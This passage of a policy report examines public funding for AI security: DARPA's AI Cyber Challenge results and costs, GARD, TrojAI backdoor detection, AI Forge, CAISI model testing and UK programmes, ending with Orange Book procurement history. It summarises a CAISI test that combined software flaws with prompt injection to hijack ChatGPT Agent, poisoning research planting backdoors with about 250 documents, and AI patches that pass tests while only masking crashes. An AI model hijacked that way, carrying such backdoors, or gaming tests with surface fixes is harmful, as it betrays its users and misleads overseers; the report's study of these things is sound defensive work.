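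A government could get an answer sooner by paying testers to attack the winners of a grant competition and the applicants that narrowly lost. If planted instructions hijacked the AI agents of 30 out of 100 losers but only 15 out of 100 winners, the difference would probably not be due to chance. The losers would have little reason to volunteer, so the government would need to require all applicants to consent to testing when they apply. The testers would also have to keep trying new attacks, or companies would learn to defend only against the ones in the test.

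## What did DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge produce for its money?

The AI Cyber Challenge was a US government competition, held from 2023 to 2025, to build AI systems that find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help. It is the best-documented prize for AI-enabled cyber defence. The organisers planted flaws in copies of real programs so they could measure what each entry found and fixed. Most studies of grants have to use patents or investment to measure results.

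DARPA ran the competition with ARPA-H, a government health research agency. ARPA-H committed $20 million to the prizes and to getting the tools into use, according to its *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. DARPA first offered $18.5 million in prizes, as MeriTalk reported, and later raised the total to $29.5 million.

### How DARPA paid the teams

| Date | Stage | Recipients | Amount |
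|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Small-business awards | Seven companies, $1 million each | $7 million |
| August 2024 | Semifinal | Seven finalists, $2 million each | $14 million |
| August 2025 | Final | Top three teams | $8.5 million |
| To March 2026 | Follow-on work on real software | Finalists | $830,000 of $1.4 million |

DARPA (2024) gave the first $7 million to small companies to develop their systems before any of them had competed, so this money worked much like a grant. By the time the final began, DARPA had awarded $21 million, or 71 per cent of the prize money. Early payments made it easier for small teams to take part, but they moved much of the risk of failure from the entrants to the government.

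To accept the semifinal prizes and enter the final, teams had to agree to release their systems as open-source software, according to DARPA (2024). The prize money therefore paid for tools that the winners' rivals could also use.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also each donated $350,000 in model credits for the final, or $50,000 per team (DARPA, 2025). They and Microsoft had provided credits for the semifinal.

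### Points for patches

In the final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 challenges. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the scoring and results. They had access to the competition's records and the finalists' code, though some of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, or at Kudu Dynamics, which helped organise the event.

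A team could earn 2 points for a proof (an input that triggers a flaw), 6 for a patch, and 1 for correctly judging whether an automated bug report was genuine. The value of each submission fell steadily to half by the deadline. Teams also earned points for linking a proof to the right patch, and lost points if the link was wrong.

Suppose a team submitted a proof immediately and a patch halfway through the time allowed. It would get 2 points for the proof and 4.5 for the patch. Linking them correctly would add half of that sum, 3.25 points, for a total of 9.75. The organisers then multiplied the team's score on each challenge by

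1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. If half were wrong, the score would fall by 6 per cent, to 9.14. If 60 per cent were wrong, it would fall by 13 per cent.

The penalty was mild because the organisers wanted teams to try new techniques. A maintainer who had to read all those bad patches would probably want a harsher one. The security company Theori still lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy and finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, another security company. Without the penalties, Theori would have come second and won $3 million instead of $1.5 million.

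### What the finalists found

The finalists together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

Two sets of percentages for these results are in circulation. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, Andrew Carney, who managed the programme, said the teams had found 77 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 61 per cent, based on a total of 70. MeriTalk repeated these figures. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raises the shares to 86 and 68 per cent. Its corrected announcement also describes the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws "identified", but the 43 flaws patched are 80 per cent of the 54 that teams found.

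In the semifinal, teams had found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 25 per cent. Better technology explains only part of the improvement in the final. Semifinalists had four hours and $100 for each challenge, according to AFCEA. Finalists had six or 12 hours and spent an average of about $970 per challenge on computing and models.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these and 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues count 25 flaws and 12 patches. Their list includes 15 flaws in Java programs, 14 of which made the program run out of memory or stack space. Flaws like these can crash a hospital's software, but they don't usually let an attacker take control of it.

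### Reliability mattered more than clever methods

Team Atlanta, a group from universities and Samsung, won with 393 points, nearly 80 per cent more than Trail of Bits. Team Atlanta gained much of its lead in the later stages, after Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems had stopped working. Another finalist, 42-b3yond-6ug, was second-best at finding flaws but scored only 14 points for patches because of a bug in the software that submitted them. The Lacrosse system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw and then crashed.

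To see how hard the challenges were, Zhang and colleagues tried some standard tools on them. A fuzzer, which tries huge numbers of inputs to find ones that cause a crash, found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Claude Code, a general coding tool, patched 33 when given a proof of each flaw. They conclude that a system that applied such basic techniques reliably would have ranked in the top three. However, they tested the tools under ideal conditions, without having to run dozens of challenges at once.

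The finalists did improve on the standard tools, finding 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, mostly because language models could work out what kind of input a program expected. For example, a language model can read the code and write the valid PDF form needed to reach a particular flaw, whereas a fuzzer that changes a PDF file at random will rarely produce one.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

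Automatic patching remains unreliable. Zhang and colleagues reviewed by hand the patches that had passed every automated test, and rejected 38 per cent of those from Claude Code and 46 per cent of those from a simpler patching agent. Some patches stopped a crash without correcting its cause, for instance by limiting how many times an endless loop could run. One patch stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

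The competition scored patches mainly by automated tests, so some of the 43 successful ones may have similar faults. Each patch had to withstand every proof from every team, which is a stricter test than one team could run alone, but a patch that passed could still damage the program in a way that no test covers.

Generating the patches for the review cost $341 in model use, and checking them took two person-weeks. If an engineer costs $4,000 a week, checking the patches cost more than 20 times as much as generating them.

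Newer models haven't solved this problem. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws and found that few patches fixed the whole problem without changing how the software behaved. They chose complicated flaws, so the models would probably do better on ordinary ones. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, October 2026) reported that benchmark scores often fail to distinguish a real fix from one that only stops the crash. A government that paid for every patch that passed automated tests would therefore pay for some incorrect patches.

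### What the $152 figure leaves out

DARPA said the systems cost about $152 per task, whereas bug bounties, which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. In his slides, Carney defines the figure as the cost per successful proof, patch, bug-report judgement or link. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and models in the final, including $82,000 on models.

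Dividing $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, far more than 63 planted flaws could provide unless many were repeated proofs of the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures for each team imply about 430 successes without repeats, at roughly $830 each. All seven teams worked on the same software, so the cost was about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. A bounty also pays for a new flaw in software that people use, whereas nearly all of these flaws were artificial.

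The $152 also excludes the cost of developing the systems. The prizes alone were 82 times the running costs of the final, and DARPA had to pay for staff, test equipment and planting flaws by hand. But development is a one-off cost, so the cost per flaw falls as the tools are used more. If, for example, finding and fixing a flaw costs $5,000 with an engineer and $1,000 with one of the new systems, including the time to check the patch, the systems would have to handle about 7,400 flaws to save as much as the prizes cost.

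### After the final

DARPA and ARPA-H offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite. The agencies paid out $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw. That is 66 times the advertised $152, but the money also rewarded teams for working with the maintainers.

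The systems needed changes before they were useful outside the competition. They had to produce reports that people could read and handle software that lacked the ready-made tests DARPA had supplied. Trail of Bits built a completely new system to examine medical devices, because their code isn't in the form the competition used. The company has since worked with the US health department to fix many flaws in such devices. Cybersecurity Dive considers this work the greatest success so far with critical infrastructure.

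Theori now sells its system, but a researcher there said it had signed agreements with "fewer than five" infrastructure organisations. Some potential customers couldn't get permission to use it, and others thought their own staff were sufficient.

The finalists say their tools are much cheaper to run than the large AI companies' products. Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 or more on Claude tokens and find little of value. The finalists stand to benefit from this comparison, and their own systems depended heavily on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anyone can copy the code, but most users would therefore still have to pay an AI company to run it as designed.

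### What would have happened without the prize?

Commercial models improved so quickly that similar tools might have appeared soon without the challenge. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that 55 per cent of the models tested by the security company Forescout in 2025 failed basic vulnerability-finding tasks. In 2026, all of them succeeded, and half could also write working attack code. Forescout sells security products, so it benefits from alarming results, but Project Glasswing also showed how fast these abilities were growing.

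Anthropic announced Mythos Preview eight months after DARPA's final. On a pessimistic view, models like Mythos then made the competition's systems redundant, and the prizes yielded only the roughly 100 real flaws the finalists had found by then, at $300,000 each.

This is probably too harsh, because the teams went on finding flaws and anyone can still use their code. Trail of Bits later became OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, so some of the experience that DARPA paid for may have improved a commercial programme. The prize also rewarded patching flaws three times as highly as finding them, when companies were increasingly able to find flaws faster than maintainers could fix them. The challenge probably did more for open tools for testing patches than for AI's ability to find flaws, which was improving rapidly without it.

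No comparison group exists to show what the entrants would have built without a prize. DARPA could have learned more by also recording what the unsuccessful applicants for the $1 million awards built over the next two years. Zhang and colleagues suggest that organisers of future competitions enter their own basic system. This would show how much the entrants had added to existing technology, though not whether they would have done the same work without a prize.

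### When to offer a prize and when to give a grant

*Federal Prize Competitions* (Crawford and Wulkan, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers 814 US government competitions held between 2010 and 2020. The prizes totalled about $243 million, or 0.02 per cent of federal research spending. The 71 competitions on AI offered $21 million in total, less than the AI Cyber Challenge alone.

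Crawford and Wulkan think prizes suit problems that a sponsor can define clearly, with public rules and an obvious way to pick the winner. The sponsor can then set an ambitious goal without paying for failure. In DARPA's first race for driverless vehicles, none finished, so DARPA kept the $1 million prize. Five finished the following year, and the winner received $2 million. Prizes are a poor substitute for long-term basic research. Even Mayhem, the machine that won DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016, drew on years of previous work.

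The military later awarded Mayhem's makers contracts worth $8 million and $45 million. Crawford and Wulkan therefore advise agencies to plan how they will buy a winning product before they announce the prize. The AI Cyber Challenge offered introductions to possible customers and a follow-on fund, but the fund's $1.4 million, shared among seven teams, is small by comparison. Crawford and Wulkan's evidence comes mostly from successful cases and the sponsors' own accounts, and they don't compare prizes with grants for the same problem.

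In AI security, a prize would suit backdoor detection. The organisers could train 100 models, hide backdoors in half of them and score each team on how many it identified. A similar student competition in 2020 offered only $2,250 for removing unwanted behaviour from a model with a hidden backdoor. A prize for resisting prompt injection would be harder to judge because the organisers would need to pay skilled attackers throughout the competition.

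Grants are better than prizes for work with no clear endpoint, such as maintaining an open-source library or studying why models confuse instructions with data. They also avoid some duplication. Of the 42 teams in the semifinal, 35 won nothing in that round. If each of them spent $300,000, they did $10.5 million of work at little cost to the government, but much of it probably repeated what other teams did. As in Varian's best-shot case, this duplication is wasteful only if the government already knows which team to back.

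### The tools can help attackers too

DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems, which can find flaws for attackers as well as defenders. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, told Cybersecurity Dive that the same tools could give attackers an advantage. Requiring the systems to patch flaws too doesn't remove this risk, because an attacker can use only the part that finds them.

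Zhang and colleagues reply that these systems also repair software, and that defenders benefit if they can find and patch flaws before attackers exploit them. The competition's proofs also only had to trigger a flaw, for example by crashing a program, and turning a crash into a break-in takes further work. However, Forescout's results suggest that AI can increasingly do that work.

The evidence so far is moderately reassuring. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, about the same proportion as for other flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. He thinks AI currently helps defenders more than attackers. But his figures cover only publicly reported flaws. If an attacker finds a flaw with AI and keeps it secret, it won't be counted until somebody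 discovers the attack and works out that AI was used to find the flaw.

Public reports of flaws can help attackers. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes a flaw in remote-access software that an AI agent discovered and attackers exploited within four days of its disclosure. Researchers at Google found that half of the flaws AI probably discovered let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer, compared with 26 per cent of other flaws. They think this is largely because defenders direct AI at the most sensitive software. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and the researchers suspect that AI is helping attackers turn published patches into attacks.

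The defenders' argument therefore depends on how quickly users install patches, which the competition didn't measure. If commercial models would soon have given attackers the same abilities, publishing the finalists' systems did little extra harm, but by the same reasoning it did less extra good. A funder can improve the balance by paying for repairs instead of discoveries, for example by withholding half of each award until the maintainer has accepted the patch and released it to users.

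## What have research partnerships on AI security done so far?

Research partnerships on AI security have so far done more to improve the testing of AI systems under attack than to produce reliable defences. In these partnerships, public agencies pay for much of the work and companies contribute researchers, models, computing or money. Governments have mostly relied on them to protect AI systems themselves, whereas DARPA designed the AI Cyber Challenge to produce AI that protects other software.

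### GARD and TrojAI

DARPA's programme on Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) sought defences against inputs made to fool AI systems. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), the DARPA official Matt Turek gives the example of a sticker that could make an image-recognition system mistake a tank for a school bus. Earlier defences tended to stop one kind of attack and fail against others. According to DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*, the agency wanted defences that worked against broad categories of attack and planned to test them in realistic scenarios.

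DARPA's GARD programme paid companies as well as universities to do research on AI security. Intel led a four-year, multimillion-dollar project with Georgia Tech, according to I-Connect007's *Intel Joins GA Tech in Darpa Program to Mitigate Machine Learning Attacks*. Researchers from IBM, Google and other organisations produced public tools, including Armory, a testbed where developers can test their defences against known attacks. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024, the programme's last year.

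IBM had an open-source collection of attacks and defences, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, before GARD began. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* that the programme "made it better". GARD therefore deserves credit for the improvements but not for the whole toolbox.

The testing tools now have users. DARPA gave some of them to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, and IBM worked with that office on a version of the toolbox for drones and surveillance, according to the project page *DATAWorks*. Any developer can also install *Armory-library*, which is based on GARD's testing methods.

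There is less evidence that the defences work well. Turek called them "state-of-the-art", but even the best available defence can fail often. In 2026, DARPA was still asking researchers to replace "ad-hoc evaluations" of robustness with tests that officials could trust.

The problem had also changed by the time GARD ended. Many of its examples involved altered images, such as pictures of tanks with stickers on them, but companies that use AI agents now worry more about malicious text. A bank can't use those image tests to find out whether an email could hijack its agent.

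IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme called TrojAI to detect backdoors in AI models. NIST tested the detectors on collections of models, about half of which contained backdoors, and kept some models secret so that teams couldn't tune their detectors to them.

A good score on such a test can be misleading, because backdoors are probably much rarer outside it. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90 per cent of both poisoned and clean models. If half the models are poisoned, nine out of ten of its alarms are correct. But if only 10 of the 10,000 models on a download site are poisoned, it will flag nine of those and 999 clean ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct.

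After several years of work on backdoors, experts were still not confident of quick progress. In the 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues, four specialists gave the detection of modified models or poisoned data an average of 4 out of 5 for importance, but 3, the neutral score, for whether another $10 million would bring significant progress.

### AI Forge

AI Forge opened to universities in 2026 and pays them to work on problems that AI companies and national security agencies helped choose. DARPA developed it with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models. In January 2026, eight frontier AI companies met chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies to agree on the problems, which cover AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial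 robustness.

Five of the 15 challenges concern adversarial robustness. DARPA wants models that stay reliable when attackers have poisoned some of their training data, and defences that adapt to attackers, perhaps other AI systems, that probe for weaknesses thousands of times a second. It also wants groups of agents that keep working after an attacker takes over some of them, and systems that learn safely from new data while in use. The fifth challenge is to measure robustness well enough for officials to decide whether a system is fit to deploy.

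The five don't include protecting model weights from theft. This makes sense if developers already have a strong reason to guard their own property, because the money can then go to problems they neglect.

DARPA argues that private industry underfunds work on all these challenges because they lack an "immediate commercial payoff". This is more convincing for some challenges than for others. Few businesses need a drone swarm that keeps working after an enemy has captured part of it. But banks already want protection for their AI agents against attackers who keep trying new prompts, and start-ups are competing to sell it to them. Public research on that problem is more likely to duplicate private work.

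It could still be worthwhile, because a company that finds a better defence may keep it secret. GovSignals, which runs the programme's website, says in *About AI Forge* that projects should release their results under permissive open-source licences, so rival companies could use them.

The projects are short and fairly small. Marge manages AI Forge for DARPA and offers universities between $750,000 and $3 million or more for up to a year's work (*Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, 2026). The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads, with cloud computing and access to models provided in addition.

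DARPA expects to make "several" awards a year, but its announcements don't give a total budget. Eight awards at the first round's cap would cost $12 million, about what Anthropic spent on research and development every five hours in the first half of 2026.

DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities about their interest. By August, the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. If all 129 competed for eight awards, about one in 16 would succeed. Each university may submit only one proposal per round, so many good ideas will probably never reach DARPA's reviewers.

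The agenda has already changed. The second-round list in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* adds a fourth research area, AI assurance, and cuts adversarial robustness from five challenges to two. These are keeping systems working against attackers who adapt and restoring systems after a successful attack. Poisoned training data no longer has its own challenge. DARPA plans to revise the agenda every six months, which helps it respond to new threats, but a university proposal that narrowly misses selection in one round may not fit the next.

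### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI's agreements with AI developers provide model access rather than research grants. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. Developers often remove some of a model's safeguards first so testers can see what it would do without them. Experts from other agencies can join the testing, some of which can take place in classified facilities.

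CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. Many such evaluations measure what a model could help an attacker do rather than how well the model resists attack. The number of evaluations also doesn't show whether any product became more secure.

In September 2025, OpenAI described a case in which a research partnership led to a product fix. CAISI, a small public team, had found two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI's engineers at first thought an attacker couldn't use. CAISI's testers combined the flaws with a prompt injection and took control of the agent about half the time. Once OpenAI knew this, it had good reason to fix the flaws, and it did so within one business day.

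CAISI has begun other projects that may help buyers. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI is working on standards for AI agents and, with the nonprofit OpenMined, on ways to test systems while keeping data confidential. If those methods work, a developer could let outsiders test a model without revealing its trade secrets.

### Britain's laboratory and institute

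The UK government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024 with about £8 million. Its members include Oxford University, Queen's University Belfast, the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI), two government departments and the intelligence agencies. Plexal, an innovation company, connects the laboratory with industry. It invites businesses to describe their problems in adopting AI and to share real examples of vulnerabilities, and it offers start-ups a chance to test products in realistic conditions.

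Those examples could be as useful as funding, because academic researchers can invent attacks on a model but rarely know how a hospital has connected that model to its patient records. Plexal describes the laboratory's aims and members in much more detail than its results, so it is hard to judge what the first £8 million bought.

Britain's AI Security Institute does much of its work with its own staff. According to press reports, an October 2026 budget package added £120 million to the institute's £240 million from the 2025 Spending Review, though the totals in those reports conflict.

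The Institute also runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million research fund to which OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. It made 60 grants in its first round. Alignment research is meant to make AI systems do what people intend. It overlaps with AI security, since a system that reliably follows its user's wishes should be harder to hijack, but most of the fund shouldn't count as spending on defence against attackers.

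The Institute has also done research directly with companies. In 2025, it worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to train language models of different sizes on poisoned data. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor in models of every size tested. For a large collection, that is far below the 0.001 per cent estimate, so collecting more data may protect a model less than developers had hoped. The backdoor only made the models write gibberish, and a more harmful one might be harder to install.

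| Programme | Who pays | Who sets the agenda | What companies contribute | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARD | DARPA | DARPA | Research teams, on contract | Testbed, improved toolbox, training materials |
| TrojAI | IARPA | IARPA | Some research teams, on contract | Test models and a public ranking of detectors |
| AI Forge | US agencies, with companies in the forum that funds projects | Government, after consulting eight companies | Advice, models and computing | Two research agendas; no projects listed by August 2026 |
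| CAISI agreements | Government pays its testers | CAISI and the developers | Models, often with fewer safeguards | More than 40 evaluations, few of them public |
| Laboratory for AI Security Research | UK government at launch | Government and research partners | Problems and examples of vulnerabilities | Events and support for start-ups |
| Alignment Project | UK government, companies and other donors | AI Security Institute | Money and computing | 60 first-round grants |

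### Dependence on the companies

CAISI tests companies' models under voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes a finding could refuse to share its next model. CAISI can reduce that risk by keeping its results private, but then customers can't use them to choose a safer product.

The arrangement is still better than having developers pay for their own tests. Under the Common Criteria, vendors could look for a lenient laboratory, but a developer that wants the US government's view of its model can't choose its evaluator in the same way. Testers with only the public version of a product also can't examine it before release or see how it behaves without safeguards. The ChatGPT Agent case suggests that developers will accept bad news, at least when they can fix the problem quickly and in private. The relationship would be under more strain if a flaw were expensive to fix and CAISI wanted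 to publicise it.

Companies can also influence what researchers study. DARPA tells frontier AI companies that AI Forge will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future systems. A developer might use that influence to favour tests that its own products pass, and would have little reason to suggest a project that compares rival agents under attack and publishes the scores.

However, companies know a lot about how their systems fail, and researchers who ignore them may spend a year on a problem that developers have already solved. A governing council chooses AI Forge's projects, and open licences prevent a company from suppressing the results. In the Alignment Project, 79 per cent of the money comes from sources other than OpenAI. A government that wanted more protection from company influence could reserve a third of each budget for topics no company had helped to choose.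 It could also publish the topics companies proposed, so that outsiders could compare them with those that received funding.

Company donations, like public grants, may not add to total research funding. If OpenAI would have given £5.6 million to similar researchers anyway, its contribution did not increase total research, though the Institute now has a say in who receives the money. That could be an improvement, since researchers paid through a public fund may feel freer to criticise OpenAI.

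Small budgets make researchers more dependent on AI companies. A university team with $1.5 million can't train its own frontier model, so it needs a company's permission to study one closely. Some respondents in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues raised related concerns, and one wanted funders to help independent researchers and academic laboratories work with the most advanced models.

### Changes of government

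Political turnover has disrupted the American programmes. The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI in 2025. By October 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", AI Forge's website was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes how NASA hurried to change its communications and digital systems to comply. Such changes leave staff less time for other work.

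NIST's consortium on AI safety is a larger group that advises on measurement. It began in 2024 with about 200 members and grew to about 280. In 2026, NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and gave it six task groups, none of them specifically about protecting AI systems from attack. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST has published no record of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements. Without one, outsiders cannot tell what work the change interrupted.

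CAISI's testing has fared better under the new administration, which renegotiated the earlier agreements and added to them. Its AI Action Plan also called for the research programme that became AI Forge. Developers have reasons to keep cooperating under any government, including the hope of selling to it. If a programme publishes its tools as it goes, as GARD did, those tools remain available even if a later government cancels it.

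### What experts would fund

O'Brien and colleagues tried to find out where a modest research budget would do the most good. They invited 515 researchers to take part in a survey, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Participants rated research areas in fields they knew from 1 to 5 for importance and expected progress. For importance, they rated how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage. Each area's score is its average importance rating multiplied by its average rating for expected progress.

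| Research area | Importance | Progress with $10 million | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, awareness of being tested and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
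| Testing cyber abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| Security of systems with many agents (ranked eighth) | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 |
| Protecting model weights and their keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.63 |
| Controlling access to AI systems | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |

The top five areas are mostly about finding out what AI systems can do. Multi-agent security, in eighth place, is the highest-ranked area that is clearly about protecting AI systems from attack. Access control is important but comes last in the table because it needs more than a small grant. The ranking is therefore a guide to spending $10 million, and a government with $500 million might sensibly choose different areas.

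The exact order means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it 5. If one of them had given it 4, it would have scored 19.83 and come third. The survey's list of the 15 most promising areas is also supposed to require an average of at least 4 on both ratings, but two of the 15 fall short on progress. Specialists may also overrate their own subjects. The broad preference for testing and monitoring is more reliable because it appears across many areas, and the five areas with the most agreement among participants all involve evaluation, monitoring or detection.

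*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) turns similar priorities into a plan for the US government, published by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank. Kraprayoon also co-wrote the survey, so the plan is not independent support for its findings.

Kraprayoon accepts that companies will fix failures that quickly cost them money, such as a chatbot that gives customers bad advice. He expects them to neglect basic research on how new abilities emerge, protection of AI infrastructure against hostile states, and failures that arise when many agents interact, where it may be unclear who is liable. He proposes a consortium of government, universities and AI companies, led by DARPA and NSF, to work on these problems. He also wants fast grants for basic research and a fellowship for young researchers, some of whom would award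 the grants. The fellowship and its grants would cost about $40 million a year, though he suggests a pilot could start at $5–10 million.

AI Forge, which came about a year later, closely resembles the proposed consortium. One difference is who owns the results. Kraprayoon would let companies keep full commercial rights in return for access to their models and computing, while the government could use the results for its own purposes. That would give companies more reason to join, but competitors might not be able to use a defence that taxpayers had helped to fund. AI Forge's open licences make the results more widely useful, but may make companies less willing to provide their best models.

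Kraprayoon also thinks the type of funding should depend on how mature the technology is. He argues that fast grants suit early ideas, while a secure computing cluster for training large models may need a dedicated research organisation or an advance market commitment. AI Forge has no obvious place for work of that kind, because its projects are too small and too short and its rules exclude the US national laboratories, several of which already run very large computers under tight security. A separate programme could give those laboratories and the companies that own AI data centres several years to work together, testing protections for model weights on working machines.

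## Has government purchasing made commercial computer security better?

A purchasing rule gives vendors a reason to adopt a defence, because a government that buys a lot of software can refuse products without it. Without such a rule, vendors may not adopt even a good defence that a research programme has produced. If a vendor sells the same product to everyone, banks and hospitals get the protection too, even if they can't judge security for themselves.

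The United States has used purchasing rules to try to improve ordinary computer security since the 1980s, and Britain has done so since 2014. The rules led vendors to add some useful features to commercial products and fix some flaws, but there is little evidence that they made the products harder to break into.

### When it pays a vendor to comply

Suppose a software company earns $2 million a year in profit from government agencies and $18 million from other customers, and each version of its product sells for five years. Agencies then bring in $10 million in profit per version. If agencies will buy only products that meet a security condition, and meeting it costs $6 million per version, the company gains $4 million by complying. If complying costs $15 million, the company will give up its government business unless other customers will pay for the extra security.

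Other customers benefit from the government's security requirements only if they get the same version of the product. The company will sell that version to everyone if maintaining a second one would cost more than it would save. But if the requirements make the product slow or awkward to use, the company has a reason to sell private customers a version without them.

Competition can spread the benefit further. The National Academies' 1991 chapter *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well* observes that the first vendor with a secure product had only a year or two to charge extra for it before customers expected the same from every vendor. This was good for customers but made vendors reluctant to go first, and a guaranteed government order could have offset that reluctance.

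### The Orange Book

In the 1960s, the US military began to share computers among people with different security clearances. A Pentagon task force advised in 1970 that no existing technology could reliably keep secrets from uncleared users of the same machine. The government first paid contractors to build custom secure systems. In the late 1970s it decided instead to publish security criteria, evaluate commercial products against them, and let agencies buy the ones that passed. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives the fullest history. Lipner had experience with both government and industry, having reviewed the criteria before publication and later worked for Microsoft.

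The criteria came out in 1983 as the Orange Book. A centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) graded products from D, the lowest, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. A C2 system let users control who could open their files and kept a log of what they did. From B1 upwards, the system also labelled files by how secret they were and stopped anyone from copying secret information into a file that less trusted people could read.

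Officials expected vendors to get their existing products rated C2 and then move to higher ratings as demand grew, but few did. By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems were rated B2 or above. That year Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled the evaluation of a high-security system because too few customers wanted it. IBM built a B2 version of an operating system for personal computers, then gave it to a consulting company instead of continuing to market it.

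Private customers turned out not to want secrecy labels, and the labels didn't always suit the military either. When the Naval Research Laboratory tried a strictly labelled system for military messages, users found it almost unusable.

Evaluation was also slow. The National Academies found that the NSA's centre was completing about five evaluations a year in 1990, partly because many of its evaluators had little experience with complex systems. One staff member told the Academies' committee, "We don't speed things up." Vendors took three to six years to develop and release a product, and ratings often arrived after newer technology had replaced it.

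Vendors couldn't be sure what would pass, either. A draft of the criteria named RACF, IBM's mainframe security software, as an example of a C2 product, but in 1984 the evaluators gave it only C1. Lipner recalls that RACF did not guarantee that new files would be free of data left over from deleted ones, and that IBM's engineers thought ensuring this would slow the product too much. Evaluators later asked for detailed design documents even for C2 products, although the Orange Book required very little documentation at that level. Vendors hired people to write documents that their engineers didn't use.

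Meanwhile, agencies kept buying unrated products. The National Academies committee looked at 30 federal tenders from around 1989. Five had no security requirements, and only six specified audit features such as the logs that every C2 system had to keep. The Air Force dropped a C2 requirement from a tender for personal computers because no suitable product was available. It also adopted a secure database from Sybase before the NSA had finished its criteria for databases. These were sensible decisions for an agency that needed a computer or a database, but they showed vendors that unrated products would still sell.

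### C2 by '92

In 1987, the government tried to create the missing demand. A national policy with the slogan "C2 by '92" gave agencies and their contractors five years to install C2 protection on shared systems that held classified or sensitive information.

Lipner's figures show 20 completed evaluations from 1984 to 1990, 10 in 1991 and 1992, and 46 from 1993 to 1998. Some of these evaluations were for new versions of the same product, and the busiest year was 1994, two years after the deadline. Still, the policy seems to have worked. Most vendors submitted their standard operating systems, so it became hard for an agency to buy one that hadn't been through a C2 evaluation, and officials hardly needed to enforce the rule.

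File permissions and logs, both C2 features, are common today, and private customers got them as well as the government. Vendors could add them to existing products, whereas a B2 system often needed a new design and had few buyers outside government. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added the C2 features anyway. Many probably would have, since companies were connecting more people to the same machines and needed a way to separate users.

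It is also unclear how much security the rating provided. One panellist at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) said of C2 that "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't". Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good, largely because it drew researchers and vendors into working on features that customers never used. He thinks the government was too small a part of the market to change how vendors built their products.

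### A secure telephone

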